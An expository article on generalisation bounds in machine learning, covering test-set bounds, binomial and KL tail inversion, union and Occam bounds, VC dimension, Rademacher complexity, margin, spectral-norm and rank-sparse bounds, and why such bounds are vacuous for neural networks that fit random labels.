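# Generalisation bounds built from training error and a complexity term, and their correction for use in place of validation error

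## Training error, true error and the three jobs of an error figure

In machine learning, a generalisation bound is an upper limit on the error that a trained model will make on new data. It is computed from a sample and holds with a probability chosen in advance. Most such bounds add the model's average error on its training examples to a complexity term, which accounts for the fact that those same examples shaped the model. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) traces the theory to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis's work in the late 1960s and 1970s, and to Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework of "probably approximately correct" learning, whose initials, PAC, appear in the names of many later bounds.

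People who build models seldom rely on these bounds. Instead, they keep some labelled examples, called a held-out set, out of training and count the model's mistakes on them. This works well, but the model can't learn from those examples. A bound computed from the training data would let the model train on all the labelled examples. For neural networks, however, such bounds are often far above the observed error, sometimes above 100%, and researchers have proposed many corrections to lower them. Whether a corrected bound can replace held-out error depends on what the figure is used for.

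### The basic quantities

A loss is a score for a single prediction, here a number between 0 (no mistake) and 1 (the worst mistake). Classification mostly uses the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the share of mistakes. Some applications need a different loss. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3 million Danish kroner, where a missed fire costs the house and a needless call to the fire brigade costs 2,000 kroner.

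Training error is the model's average loss on the examples it was trained on. True error is its expected loss on new examples from the same distribution. The generalisation gap is true error minus training error, so a model with a training error of 1% and a true error of 6% has a gap of 5 percentage points.

We cannot observe true error because we do not know the distribution of examples. Learning anything about true error from a sample requires assuming that every example, old or new, is drawn independently from the same distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, treats this as the one assumption that the user cannot verify, and all his results depend on it. He gives the example of rain forecasting, where independence is a reasonable approximation for days that are far apart. Seldin warns that a language model trained on *The Wall Street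 Journal* may change dramatically in accuracy when applied to tweets, because the distribution differs. No bound computed on the newspaper text covers that case.

The last quantity in the bound is the confidence parameter δ (delta). It is the probability, over the draw of the sample, that the bound fails because the sample is unusual. A common choice is 0.05.

### Why training error comes out too low

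If a prediction rule is fixed before any data are seen, its average loss on a sample may be above or below its true error, but averaged over samples the two are equal, because the rule is no more tailored to the examples in the sample than to future ones. Training breaks this symmetry by searching for a rule that suits the particular sample.

Seldin gives the example of a university with 200 students, where the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. We draw 100 students at random and, from the set of all possible rules, pick one that gets every drawn student right. Such a rule always exists because it only needs to memorise the answers, so training error is zero. But the draw covers at most half of the students, and on the rest the rule can do no better than guess, so its true error is at least 25%.

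Choosing the best of many rules by their training error also makes that error misleadingly low, though memorising the sample is the extreme case. If 100 rules each answer yes or no by tossing a coin, every rule has a true error of 50%. On a sample of ten examples, there is still about a 66% chance that at least one rule makes no more than one mistake, and the best performer will then have a training error of 10% or less. Seldin compares this with choosing an archer for a competition from one trial shot each, since if enough poor archers shoot, one of them will probably hit the centre.

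### The ceiling for a model that is already fixed

The simplest bound avoids the problem by using data that had no part in choosing the model. One trains the model, fixes it, and only then measures its error on n held-out examples. Practitioners call these examples a test set when they use them once in this way, and a validation set when they use them to choose between models, so a "test set" that has helped to decide between two methods has become a validation set. The chosen model's error on a validation set is again too low.

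For a fixed model the held-out losses are independent draws whose mean is the true error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent numbers between 0 and 1, limits how far such an average can stray: the probability that it falls short of its mean by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

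true error ≤ held-out error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The added margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. At δ = 0.05, a margin of one percentage point takes about 15,000 examples.

This form is convenient, but its intervals are needlessly wide when errors are rare. Langford's summer school slides, *Practical Generalization Bounds* (2005), give the example of a classifier that makes 2 errors on 100 held-out examples. With δ = 0.1 split equally between the upper and lower limits, the margin is √(ln 20 / 200) ≈ 0.122, and the interval for the true error runs from about −0.10 to 0.14. The lower limit is uninformative because an error rate cannot be negative, and the upper limit is seven times the observed rate.

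The exact calculation uses the fact that, under zero-one loss, each held-out example is like the toss of a biased coin that shows "error" with probability p, the true error. The probability of k or fewer errors in n examples is then the lower tail of a binomial distribution,

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j examples out of n. One now goes through candidate values of p and asks how surprising the observation would be under each. If the true error were 4%, two or fewer errors in 100 would turn up about 23% of the time. At 6.16% they would turn up 5% of the time, and at 8% only about 1% of the time. The ceiling is the largest p under which the observation still has a probability of at least δ, here 0.05 for the upper side, and so it is 0.0616. Statisticians call this procedure inverting the binomial tail, and the result a Clopper–Pearson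 bound. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a paper on certifying systems that may decline to answer, describes it as the largest error rate consistent with the errors seen.

Langford's slide gives the interval as 0.0045 to 0.0616. The upper end is correct, but solving directly for the lower end gives about 0.0036. This difference doesn't affect the upper bound.

Hoeffding's bound is much looser here because it does not take into account the low variance of rare errors. The variance of a zero-one loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at an error rate of one half and about 0.02 at an error rate of 2%, but Hoeffding's margin is the same for both. When errors are common, the Hoeffding and exact bounds differ little. For 38 errors in 100, again with δ = 0.1 over both sides, Langford's tutorial gives 0.26 to 0.50 by Hoeffding's formula and 0.30 to 0.47 by the exact one. With no errors the difference is large,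 since the exact upper bound is then at most ln(1/δ)/n. For 100 examples and δ = 0.05 that is 3%, against 12% from Hoeffding, and it shrinks as 1/n, while Hoeffding's shrinks as 1/√n.

Langford also warns against reporting test error as an average plus or minus two standard deviations. If a classifier makes no errors on the test set, that interval has zero width, even though a finite sample cannot prove that the true error is zero.

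The binomial calculation needs losses that are either 0 or 1. For losses that can fall anywhere between, such as the squared error of a predicted probability, the same idea works with the binary KL divergence, which measures how far apart two rates q and p are:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

kl(q‖p) is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as p moves away from q. If the true error is p, the probability that n held-out losses average q or less, for q below p, is at most e^(−n·kl(q‖p)). The ceiling is again the largest candidate p that passes the test, which here is kl(q‖p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n. No formula gives this p directly, but a computer finds it in a few steps by repeatedly halving the range. For 2 errors in 100 the ceiling is about 7.5%, between the exact 6.2% and Hoeffding's 14%. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues,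 2021) presents the KL form as a looser version of the binomial bound, which is itself tight among test-set bounds for zero-one loss. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that the KL margin is never wider than Hoeffding's.

The KL form can also be loose, because it treats every loss as a coin toss with the same mean and so ignores how little the loss may vary. In Seldin's extreme case, the loss equals exactly one half on every example, yet with 100 examples and δ = 0.05 the upper bound is still about 0.62.

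### From a fixed model to a trained one

None of these formulas is valid for training error, since all of them require a model that does not depend on the sample. Bounds for trained models repair this by adding a charge for the choice. The usual pattern, as *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives it, is that with probability at least 1 − δ

true error ≤ training error + √( (C + g(δ)) / n ),

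where g(δ) is something like ln(1/δ) and C measures complexity, for instance the logarithm of the number of models that the training procedure could have returned. For a single fixed model that logarithm is zero, and what remains is Hoeffding's bound up to a constant. Theories of generalisation differ mainly in what they put in the place of C. If C is too large the bound becomes vacuous, meaning no better than a trivial one: with C at one million and 50,000 training examples, the square root alone exceeds 4, and a ceiling of 400% on an error rate is no information at all.

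For a ceiling of 6.2% at δ = 0.05, the 95% probability refers to the random draw of the sample, because the true error of a fixed model is a fixed number. On Seldin's reading, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample does not make the model look better than it is by more than the margin. The ceiling therefore does not mean that this model's true error has a 95% probability of lying below 6.2%. If a thousand laboratories each drew their own held-out set for the same model and computed a ceiling at δ = 0.05, one would expect no more than about fifty of the ceilings to fall below the true error. An individual laboratory cannot tell whether it is among the fifty.

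A ceiling is deliberately set too high, so it is not a prediction either. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) reports a simulation with a true error of 10%, held-out sets of 200 examples and δ = 0.05. Over 200 repeated draws, the average ceiling was 14.3% by the exact binomial method and 18.7% by Hoeffding's. The ceiling also depends on the choice of δ, which has nothing to do with the model. For 2 errors in 100, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the exact ceiling from 6.2% to about 8.1%, while the best estimate of the error stays at 2%.

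### Guarantee, estimate and ranking

An error figure can do three jobs, each with its own test of success. As a guarantee, it must lie above the true error except with probability δ. A certificate, which is the value of a bound for one particular model, is a guarantee even when it is too high to be useful. As an estimate, the figure must lie close to the true error, and being too low is as bad as being too high by the same amount. As a ranking signal, it only has to put models in the right order.

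Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) give a current example of the guarantee in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They certify language models that act as safety judges, deciding whether another model's output is acceptable, and compute the certificate from the same examples that trained the judge. The certificate holds as long as the monitored model's weights, decoding procedure and system prompt, and the distribution of prompts, stay the same. If a change in deployment alters that distribution, the certificate has to be recomputed.

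Test-set error is the standard estimate of true error. For a fixed model it is right on average, but it is not an upper bound until one adds a margin.

For ranking, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) requires that, of any two trained models, the one with the higher value of the measure should also have the larger generalisation gap. Kendall's rank correlation summarises how often this happens, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) uses measures this way to screen candidate models, ordering them before anyone looks at test labels. But the order of the gaps can differ from the order of the errors. A model with 10% training error and a gap of 1 point has a smaller gap but a higher true error than one with no training error and a gap of 5 points.

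Valle-Pérez and Louis list seven requirements for a theory of generalisation, and most fall under one of these jobs. Four are that predicted error should follow true error as the data, training set size, architecture or optimiser changes, which is close to ranking. Two more are that the prediction should be close to the true error and that it should come from a theorem whose assumptions hold where the theorem is applied. The last is that the figure should take little compute. They accept that users will trade these requirements off, and that someone searching for a good architecture may care most about the trend across architectures.

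Success at one job does not bring success at another, as some invented numbers show.

| Model | True error | Held-out error | Loose bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0% | 3.8% | 61% | 6.8% |
| B | 5.0% | 5.3% | 70% | 6.4% |
| C | 6.0% | 5.7% | 83% | 6.2% |

Both bounds lie above the true error in every row. The loose bound is useless as an estimate but orders the models correctly. The tight bound is never more than 2.8 points too high, but it is lowest for C, the worst model. Held-out error is close to the true error throughout and orders the models correctly, but it is not an upper bound because it lies below the true error for A and C. Multiplying the loose bound by 0.07 gives 4.3%, 4.9% and 5.8%. These are good estimates and keep the correct order, but the guarantee is lost because the figures for B and C are now below the true error.

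In real measurements too, an error figure can do one job and fail at another. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares two bounds with the test error of trained image classifiers. The simpler bound, computed from the training set alone, had a correlation of 0.79 with test error, the same as training error by itself, so its extra term added nothing to the comparison between models. The fuller bound reached 0.99, but the term responsible correlated at 0.99 only when computed from the ImageNet validation set, and at 0.79 when computed from the training set. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, use "bound" and "measure" interchangeably because, they argue, the two differ mainly in whether they come with a formal guarantee. They recommend reading most such quantities for deep networks as diagnostics for comparison. Their tests show that comparison can also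 fail, since one of the best-regarded measures took nearly the same values on three image datasets of very different difficulty.

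## Complexity of a class of models: counting, VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and weight norms

The oldest way to define the complexity term C of a bound is to describe the whole set of models that training could have returned, regardless of which one it did return. We call this set the class H, and we must fix it before drawing the sample. If H is finite, its size |H| is all we need, and the bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality in two steps.

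### Counting the models

For one fixed model, the probability that its error on a sample is at least ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). We call such a sample misleading about that model. Since training might return any model in H, we want a sample that is not misleading about any of them.

The union bound says that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. Here the sum is |H|·e^(−2nε²). Setting it equal to δ gives 2nε² = ln|H| + ln(1/δ), and so, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

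true error ≤ training error + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The inequality holds for all the models at once, a property called uniform convergence, so it applies to whichever model the training procedure chooses.

The 100 coin-tossing rules of the previous section each have a true error of 0.5. With ten examples and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin for a single fixed rule is √(ln 20 / 20) ≈ 0.39. In about 66% of samples, the best of the 100 rules makes at most one mistake, and the fixed-rule formula puts its true error at no more than 0.49. The formula therefore fails in about 66% of samples, although it is meant to fail in only 5%. Adding ln 100 to ln 20 under the square root raises the margin to 0.62. The upper bound for a rule with one mistake is then 0.72, which is valid but nearly useless.

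Because only the logarithm of |H| enters, large classes can be affordable. A class of a million models costs ln|H| ≈ 13.8. Neural networks are far larger. Take a network with one million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, and 50,000 training examples. The weights fill 32 million bits, so there are at most 2^32,000,000 such networks, and ln|H| is about 22.2 million. The complexity term is then

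√( 22,200,000 / 100,000 ) ≈ 15,

while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Bringing the term down to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion examples. Conversely, with 50,000 examples a term of 0.1 leaves room for ln|H| ≈ 1,000, which is about 45 such weights.

### Unequal shares of the confidence parameter

The derivation above gives each model the same share of the permitted failure probability, δ/|H|. Langford presents a more flexible version, known as the Occam's razor bound. Before seeing the sample, we assign each model c a number P(c), with all the numbers adding up to at most 1, and let the bound for c fail with probability δP(c). By the union bound, the total probability of failure is still at most δ. Replacing δ by δP(c) in Hoeffding's margin gives, for every c at once,

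true error of c ≤ training error of c + √( (ln(1/P(c)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Equal shares, P(c) = 1/|H|, give the previous formula. Unequal shares also allow an infinite class, provided we can list its members one by one. Langford calls P a "prior" in quotation marks because it need not express anyone's beliefs. Any choice of P is valid if we make it before seeing the data, though a poor choice gives a high upper bound.

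Inverting the binomial tail again gives a tighter interval than the formula. Langford reuses his example of a classifier with 38 errors in 100, now counted on training examples, and gives it a share of 0.1. At the same δ, the interval for its true error is 0.22 to 0.54 by the formula and 0.26 to 0.51 by the exact calculation. The exact interval for a fixed classifier was 0.30 to 0.47, so allowing for the choice of classifier moves each limit by only 0.04. At a share of one in a million, the formula's upper limit would rise to 0.67.

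For the million-weight network, equal shares give each model a P(c) of about e^(−22,200,000), but a complexity term of 0.1 requires the trained network to have a P(c) of e^(−1,000). To reach that value, we must guess before training roughly which networks training will return, and give them larger shares. One way to express such a guess is a code that describes simple models in few bits, since a model with a b-bit description can receive the share 2^(−b).

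Langford also proves that nobody can improve this bound much without further information. For any P, sample size, δ and number of errors, he constructs a learning problem in which each classifier outputs one feature of the input as its prediction, and the classifiers' errors are independent. He sets each classifier's true error to the ceiling for the chosen number of errors. Some classifier's true error then reaches its ceiling with probability at least δ − δ², close to the δ that the bound allows.

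Because of this independence, different samples are misleading about different classifiers, so adding up the probabilities loosens the bound only slightly. At the other extreme, if every model in H were identical, the same samples would be misleading about all of them, and the fixed-model bound would hold however many copies H contained. Networks lie between these extremes because many settings of the weights give the same answers on the data, so a bound can be tightened by counting distinct answers instead of settings.

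### Counting labellings: the growth function and VC dimension

For a two-class problem, the growth function τ(m) is the largest number of ways in which models from H can label m points. It can't exceed 2^m, the number of possible labellings. H shatters a set of points if its models can produce every possible labelling of that set. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size d of the largest set that H can shatter.

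Classifiers that answer "yes" for numbers inside some interval and "no" outside it have VC dimension 2. Two points can receive any of the four labellings, since an interval can cover both, either one or neither. Three points cannot receive all eight, because no interval covers the outer two and leaves out the middle one. There are infinitely many intervals, but they produce only 5,051 of the 2^100 possible labellings of 100 points. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, any class with VC dimension d has a growth function of at most (em/d)^d for m ≥ d, so the number of labellings grows no faster than a power of m.

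We can't replace |H| with τ(n) directly, because two models that agree on the sample may disagree elsewhere and so have different true errors. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2021) describes the standard solution, which uses an imaginary second sample called a ghost sample.

Suppose some model's true error is above its ceiling. Its error rate on a ghost sample, which never has to be drawn, will be at least as high as its true error with probability over 1/4. So the probability that some model's true error is above its ceiling is at most four times the probability that some model does well on the real sample and badly on the ghost sample. We then pool the two samples. All the examples come independently from the same distribution, so every way of dividing the pool into a real and a ghost part is equally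 likely. On the pool, H produces at most τ(n + n′) labellings, where n′ is the size of the ghost sample. For each labelling, we work out the probability that a random division puts so few of the errors into the real part, then apply the union bound over the labellings.

With n′ = n and a simple inequality for the random division, a common explicit form of Vapnik's bound is

true error ≤ training error + √( (8/n)·(ln τ(2n) + ln(4/δ)) ),

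where ln τ(2n) is at most d·ln(2en/d). The complexity term shrinks roughly as √((d/n)·ln(n/d)). For intervals, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is about 6.7 percentage points, against 0.5 for a single fixed model.

Much of that difference comes from the constants. Later theorists removed the logarithm with a technique called chaining, which gives the best possible growth rate, √(d/n). But Leboeuf and colleagues calculate that one such bound becomes tighter than Vapnik's only at about 10^335 examples per unit of VC dimension. In their own bound they keep the logarithm, but compute the probability of the random division exactly and tune the size of the ghost sample. In their numerical comparisons this bound is almost never vacuous, even with 100 examples. They intend it for decision trees, rule sets and similar models, and accept that VC dimension is probably the wrong measure for very large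 neural networks.

The VC dimension of the most common kind of network is known fairly precisely. A ReLU unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. For ReLU networks with K weights and L layers, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, prove that the largest VC dimension lies between

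c·K·L·log(K/L) and C·K·L·log K,

where c and C are constants that they do not evaluate. VC dimension thus grows with depth as well as with the number of weights, and in their upper bound weights near the input count for more than weights near the output.

Their proofs give explicit numbers in particular cases. A network that reads 784-pixel MNIST images of handwritten digits through one hidden layer of 600 ReLU units to a single yes-or-no output has 471,601 weights. The upper bound on its VC dimension is about 15.3 million, while MNIST has 60,000 training images. For the lower bound, their construction gives a network with one million weights and 23 layers that shatters a set of more than 36 million points. For that architecture and 50,000 examples, τ(2n) is 2^100,000, and the complexity term in Vapnik's bound is at least √(16 ln 2) ≈ 3.3. The term will not fall below this value until the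 sample is hundreds of times larger.

Enlarging a network therefore worsens a VC bound even when the error on new data does not rise. *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks* (Bapu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that does not depend on the size of the network. In the paper's MNIST experiments, the bound agrees with the measured test error to within 22% on average. However, computing it requires the distances between training points and labelled test points. Anyone who has those labels can count the test mistakes directly, so the bound cannot replace a held-out set.

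### Fitting random signs: Rademacher complexity

VC dimension describes the worst possible placement of points. Rademacher complexity uses the points we actually have, and asks how well the class can match pure noise on them. Give each training example i a random sign εᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let ℓᵢ(h) be the loss of model h on that example. The Rademacher complexity of the class on this sample is

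R(H) = average over the signs of [ the largest value, over all h in H, of (1/n) Σ εᵢ ℓᵢ(h) ].

With a single model in H, the signs cancel on average and R(H) is zero. If H can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample, then for any draw of signs some model has loss 1 exactly where the sign is +1 and loss 0 elsewhere. The sum for that model is the share of plus signs, which averages 1/2, so R(H) is 1/2, the maximum for zero-one loss. If H has N different loss patterns on the sample, R(H) is at most √(2 ln N / n), which connects R(H) to the growth function.

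With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

true error ≤ training error + 2R(H) + 3·√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) base their results in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* on a version of this inequality. Their lemma has ln(1/δ) in the last term, but the proof gives ln(2/δ). With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 1.8 percentage points. If the class can fit every pattern, 2R(H) alone equals 1 and the bound is vacuous.

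The proof, called symmetrisation, also relies on a ghost sample:

1. Consider the largest generalisation gap of any model in H. Replacing one training example changes it by at most 1/n, so on almost every sample it is close to its average over samples.
2. To limit that average, replace each model's true error by its average loss on a ghost sample of n examples. The gap becomes a difference of losses between paired real and ghost examples.
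3. Swapping the two members of a pair reverses the sign of their difference. Since both come from the same distribution, swapping pairs at random leaves the overall average unchanged, and so we may multiply each difference by a random sign.
4. Split the signed differences into a real part and a ghost part. Each contributes one Rademacher complexity, which explains the factor 2.
5. What remains is an average of R(H) over samples. R(H) also changes little when one example changes, so its value on the sample in hand can replace the average for a small extra charge.

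Unlike VC dimension, R(H) can be small when the data are easy to describe, for instance when all the inputs lie close together. In practice, the maximum over H is hard to find, because finding the network that best matches a set of random signs is itself a training problem. A run that stops short of the best network gives too low a value. Leboeuf and colleagues count Rademacher complexity among the quantities that are hard to compute or approximate. For large networks, theorists therefore usually derive an upper bound on R(H) from the weights.

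### Margins and the size of the weights

Classification uses only the sign of a network's output or, with several classes, the position of the largest output, but the sizes of the outputs are also informative. The margin of an example is the output for the correct class minus the largest output for any other class, so it is negative when the network is wrong. If most training examples have a margin above some γ, small changes to the network do not alter its answers on those examples, so a bound needs to distinguish only between networks whose outputs differ by an amount comparable with γ.

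Bartlett turned this idea into a bound for neural networks in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* (1996). He started from the observation that networks often performed well when trained on far fewer examples than they had weights, which VC bounds could not explain. He replaced the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension, which is the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way while keeping each output at least γ away from a reference level. Two-layer networks with bounded weights and any number of units have an infinite VC dimension but a finite fat-shattering dimension.

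This bound also replaces the training error with the margin error, the share of training examples that the network gets wrong or gets right by less than γ. Training by squared error tends to keep this share low. For example, if the targets are +1 and −1 and the average squared error is 0.01, the margin error at γ = 0.5 is at most 4%.

For L layers of sigmoid units, whose response is smooth and bounded, let A be a limit on the sum of the sizes of the weights entering any unit. Bartlett's complexity term then scales as

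(cA)^(L(L+1)/2) · √( ln(input dimension) / n ),

ignoring logarithmic factors, and it contains no count of the units or weights. It supported weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights during training. But the dependence on depth is severe. With four layers the exponent is 10, so doubling A multiplies the term by 1,024. The constant c has no stated value, which rules out a certificate from this formula. The underlying theorem does have explicit constants, and with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05 it becomes vacuous as soon as the fat-shattering dimension reaches 86.

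### Spectral-norm bounds

Two bounds from 2017 reduced the dependence on depth by measuring weights differently. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input vector. With ReLU units, the product of the spectral norms over all layers limits how far the network's output can move when its input moves by one unit. Let sᵢ be the spectral norm of layer i's matrix. Let bᵢ be the sum, over the units in that layer, of the lengths of their incoming weight vectors. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's measure, which they call spectral complexity, is

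(s₁ · s₂ · … · s_L) · ( Σᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The complexity term is this quantity times the typical length of an input, divided by γ√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. A reference matrix chosen before training, such as the initial weights, can be subtracted from the layer's weights before computing bᵢ, so that bᵢ is small for a layer that barely changes during training.

Dividing by the margin in this way is essential. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network with L layers by 10 multiplies every output and every margin by 10^L, but leaves the predicted classes unchanged. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a margin bound without the norms would therefore be invalid, since one could enlarge the margins just by scaling up the weights. The product of spectral norms also grows by a factor of 10^L, so its ratio to the margin does not change.

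The proof replaces the infinite set of possible networks with a finite list, chosen so that every network behaves almost like one on the list. It builds the list layer by layer, and the spectral norms determine how much small errors in early layers grow on the way to the output. The length of the list then limits the Rademacher complexity. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) derives the other bound of that year from how much the output changes under small random changes to the weights. This bound has a similar form, with an explicit factor for the width of the network. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky show that it never improves on theirs, apart from logarithmic factors.

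The constants and logarithms are not small. When the limits on the norms are fixed in advance, the complexity term in Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's appendix has the factor 72·ln(2W)·ln(n)/√n, taking W as the largest layer width or input dimension. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 3,072 numbers per image, so the factor is at least 30. When the reference matrices are zero, the rest of the term cannot offset this factor, because an example's margin is at most √2 times its length times the product of the spectral norms, and bᵢ is at least sᵢ. If γ is no larger than the margin a typical example can have, the complexity term is therefore at least 21 for a single layer and about 490 for eight. A larger γ lowers the term but raises the margin error, and their sum stays above 1 for every network on this dataset, whatever its weights.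 Even a single layer would need about 64 million examples before the term could drop below 1.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky use the bound to compare training runs and do not report its value for any trained network. They trained a version of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random ones. The margins in the two runs looked alike before normalisation, but once divided by spectral complexity and input length, they were clearly smaller in the run with random labels. By the same measure, MNIST was easier than CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes, was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. During training, the norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but the normalised margins settled. These experiments support using this measure to rank tasks, where constant factors cancel,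 but not to estimate error.

### Low-rank weight matrices

Later work tries to exploit structure that training produces. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can send its inputs, and in deep networks trained with weight decay it is often much lower than the matrix's size would allow. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) derive bounds that improve when the rank is low, in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*. They measure each matrix by raising its singular values (the factors by which it stretches along its main directions) to a power p between 0 and 2 and adding the results. As p approaches 0, this sum approaches the rank. With larger values of p, the bound also improves for matrices that are only approximately low-rank, but the product of spectral norms reappears in it. The bound holds for all p at once, so the user can choose the best value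 for each layer after training.

For a network of width W, depth L and rank r, the p = 0 version needs a number of examples proportional to W·r·L², while counting weights gives W²·L². Suppose a network has five layers, each a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 10 whose non-zero singular values all equal 1, and trains on 50,000 examples with inputs of length 1 and a margin of 1. The table omits constants and logarithms, and assumes that the weights are spread evenly over the units and that the reference matrices are zero.

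| Bound | Complexity term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Counting weights (K = 5 million) | √(K·L/n) | 22 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | √(L·10^L/n) | 3.2 |
| Spectral norms, both 2017 versions | L·√(W·L·r/n) | 5.0 |
| Rank-sparse, p = 0 | √(W·r·L²/n) | 2.2 |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and for each of these matrices it is √10. The bound in that row, by Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, contains neither the width nor the number of weights, but it grows exponentially with depth. At eight layers it would be 126, while the rank-sparse value would be 3.6. The example also favours the norm-based bounds because each spectral norm is 1. If each were 2, these bounds would be 32 times larger unless the margins grew as well.

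All four values are above 1 even without the omitted factors. Ledent and colleagues say that earlier norm-based bounds are largely vacuous by large margins, and that their own are vacuous for large networks unless one optimises the bound aggressively. They suggest controlling the norms during training, cutting the ranks by hand, or using part of the data to choose the reference point. They also give a version that replaces part of the product of spectral norms with the size of the signals measured inside the network on the training data. These signals are usually much smaller than the product allows, so the bound can be substantially lower.

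## Why the bounds are loose for neural networks

For ordinary neural networks, the error bounds in the previous section exceed 100%, although many of these networks make few mistakes on new data. The bounds are too high mainly because they cover models that training never returns, they cover every possible distribution of examples, their proofs use loose inequalities, and they do not account for how training selected the model.

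### Four sources of slack

A uniform bound holds for every model in the class, including models that no sensible training run would produce. If a network is large enough to memorise any labels, some setting of its weights gets 50,000 training images right and 10,000 other images wrong. We could find such weights by training on all 60,000 images with wrong labels on the last 10,000. The bound must hold for this network too, although ordinary training on the 50,000 images would not produce it.

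The bounds also hold for every distribution, including one where photographs of cats and dogs are labelled by coin toss. A large network can still reach zero training error on these labels, but its true error is 50%, so a valid bound must be at least 50%. If the network also reaches zero training error on the true labels, a bound that depends only on the function class, the sample size and the training error has the same value for them, even if the true error there is 2%.

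Loose inequalities in a proof can make a bound much larger, and a better proof can then lower it for the same training procedure. A training procedure is uniformly stable with constant γ if replacing one training example never changes the loss on any example by more than γ. The classical bound on the generalisation gap of such a procedure was, apart from a constant, (γ + 1/n)·√(n·ln(1/δ)). In *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Feldman and Vondrak (2018) lowered it to √((γ + 1/n)·ln(1/δ)) without further assumptions. With 50,000 examples, γ = 1/√n ≈ 0.0045 and δ = 0.05, the classical formula gives 1.74 and theirs gives 0.12. Later proofs reached γ + 1/√n, here about 0.009 before constants and logarithms. In *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Liu and Lu (2020) showed that this rate is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

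The last reason the bounds are loose is that they do not account for how training chose the model. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and labelled by which side of a flat boundary they lie on. The learner returns the correct boundary whenever it fits the training examples, so the generalisation gap is zero. But with 50,000 examples on a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, the input nearest the boundary is typically about a millionth away, so a bound that grows as this distance shrinks is enormous. Such a bound depends only on the sample and the returned model, so it would be just as large for a learner that found the same boundary by searching through many.

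### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran the coin-toss experiment on real networks. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random class and trained several standard networks without changing the settings. The table gives their results without weight decay or other explicit regularisation. With the true labels, all four networks reached zero training error.

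| Network | Weights | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels | Test error, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 0.0% | 90.2% | 14.3% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 0.2% | 90.1% | 23.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 0.0% | 89.5% | 47.6% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 0.7% | 89.4% | 49.5% |

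Training took longer on random labels than on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, with over a million images and 1,000 classes, an Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, test error rose steadily with the share they randomised. They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072 weights, less than a tenth of the number in any network in the table.

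Explicit regularisation did not explain the difference between true and random labels. Random cropping and weight decay together lowered Inception's test error on the true labels from 14.3% to 11.0%, so most of its accuracy did not depend on them. Inception still fitted random labels perfectly with weight decay on, although AlexNet did not.

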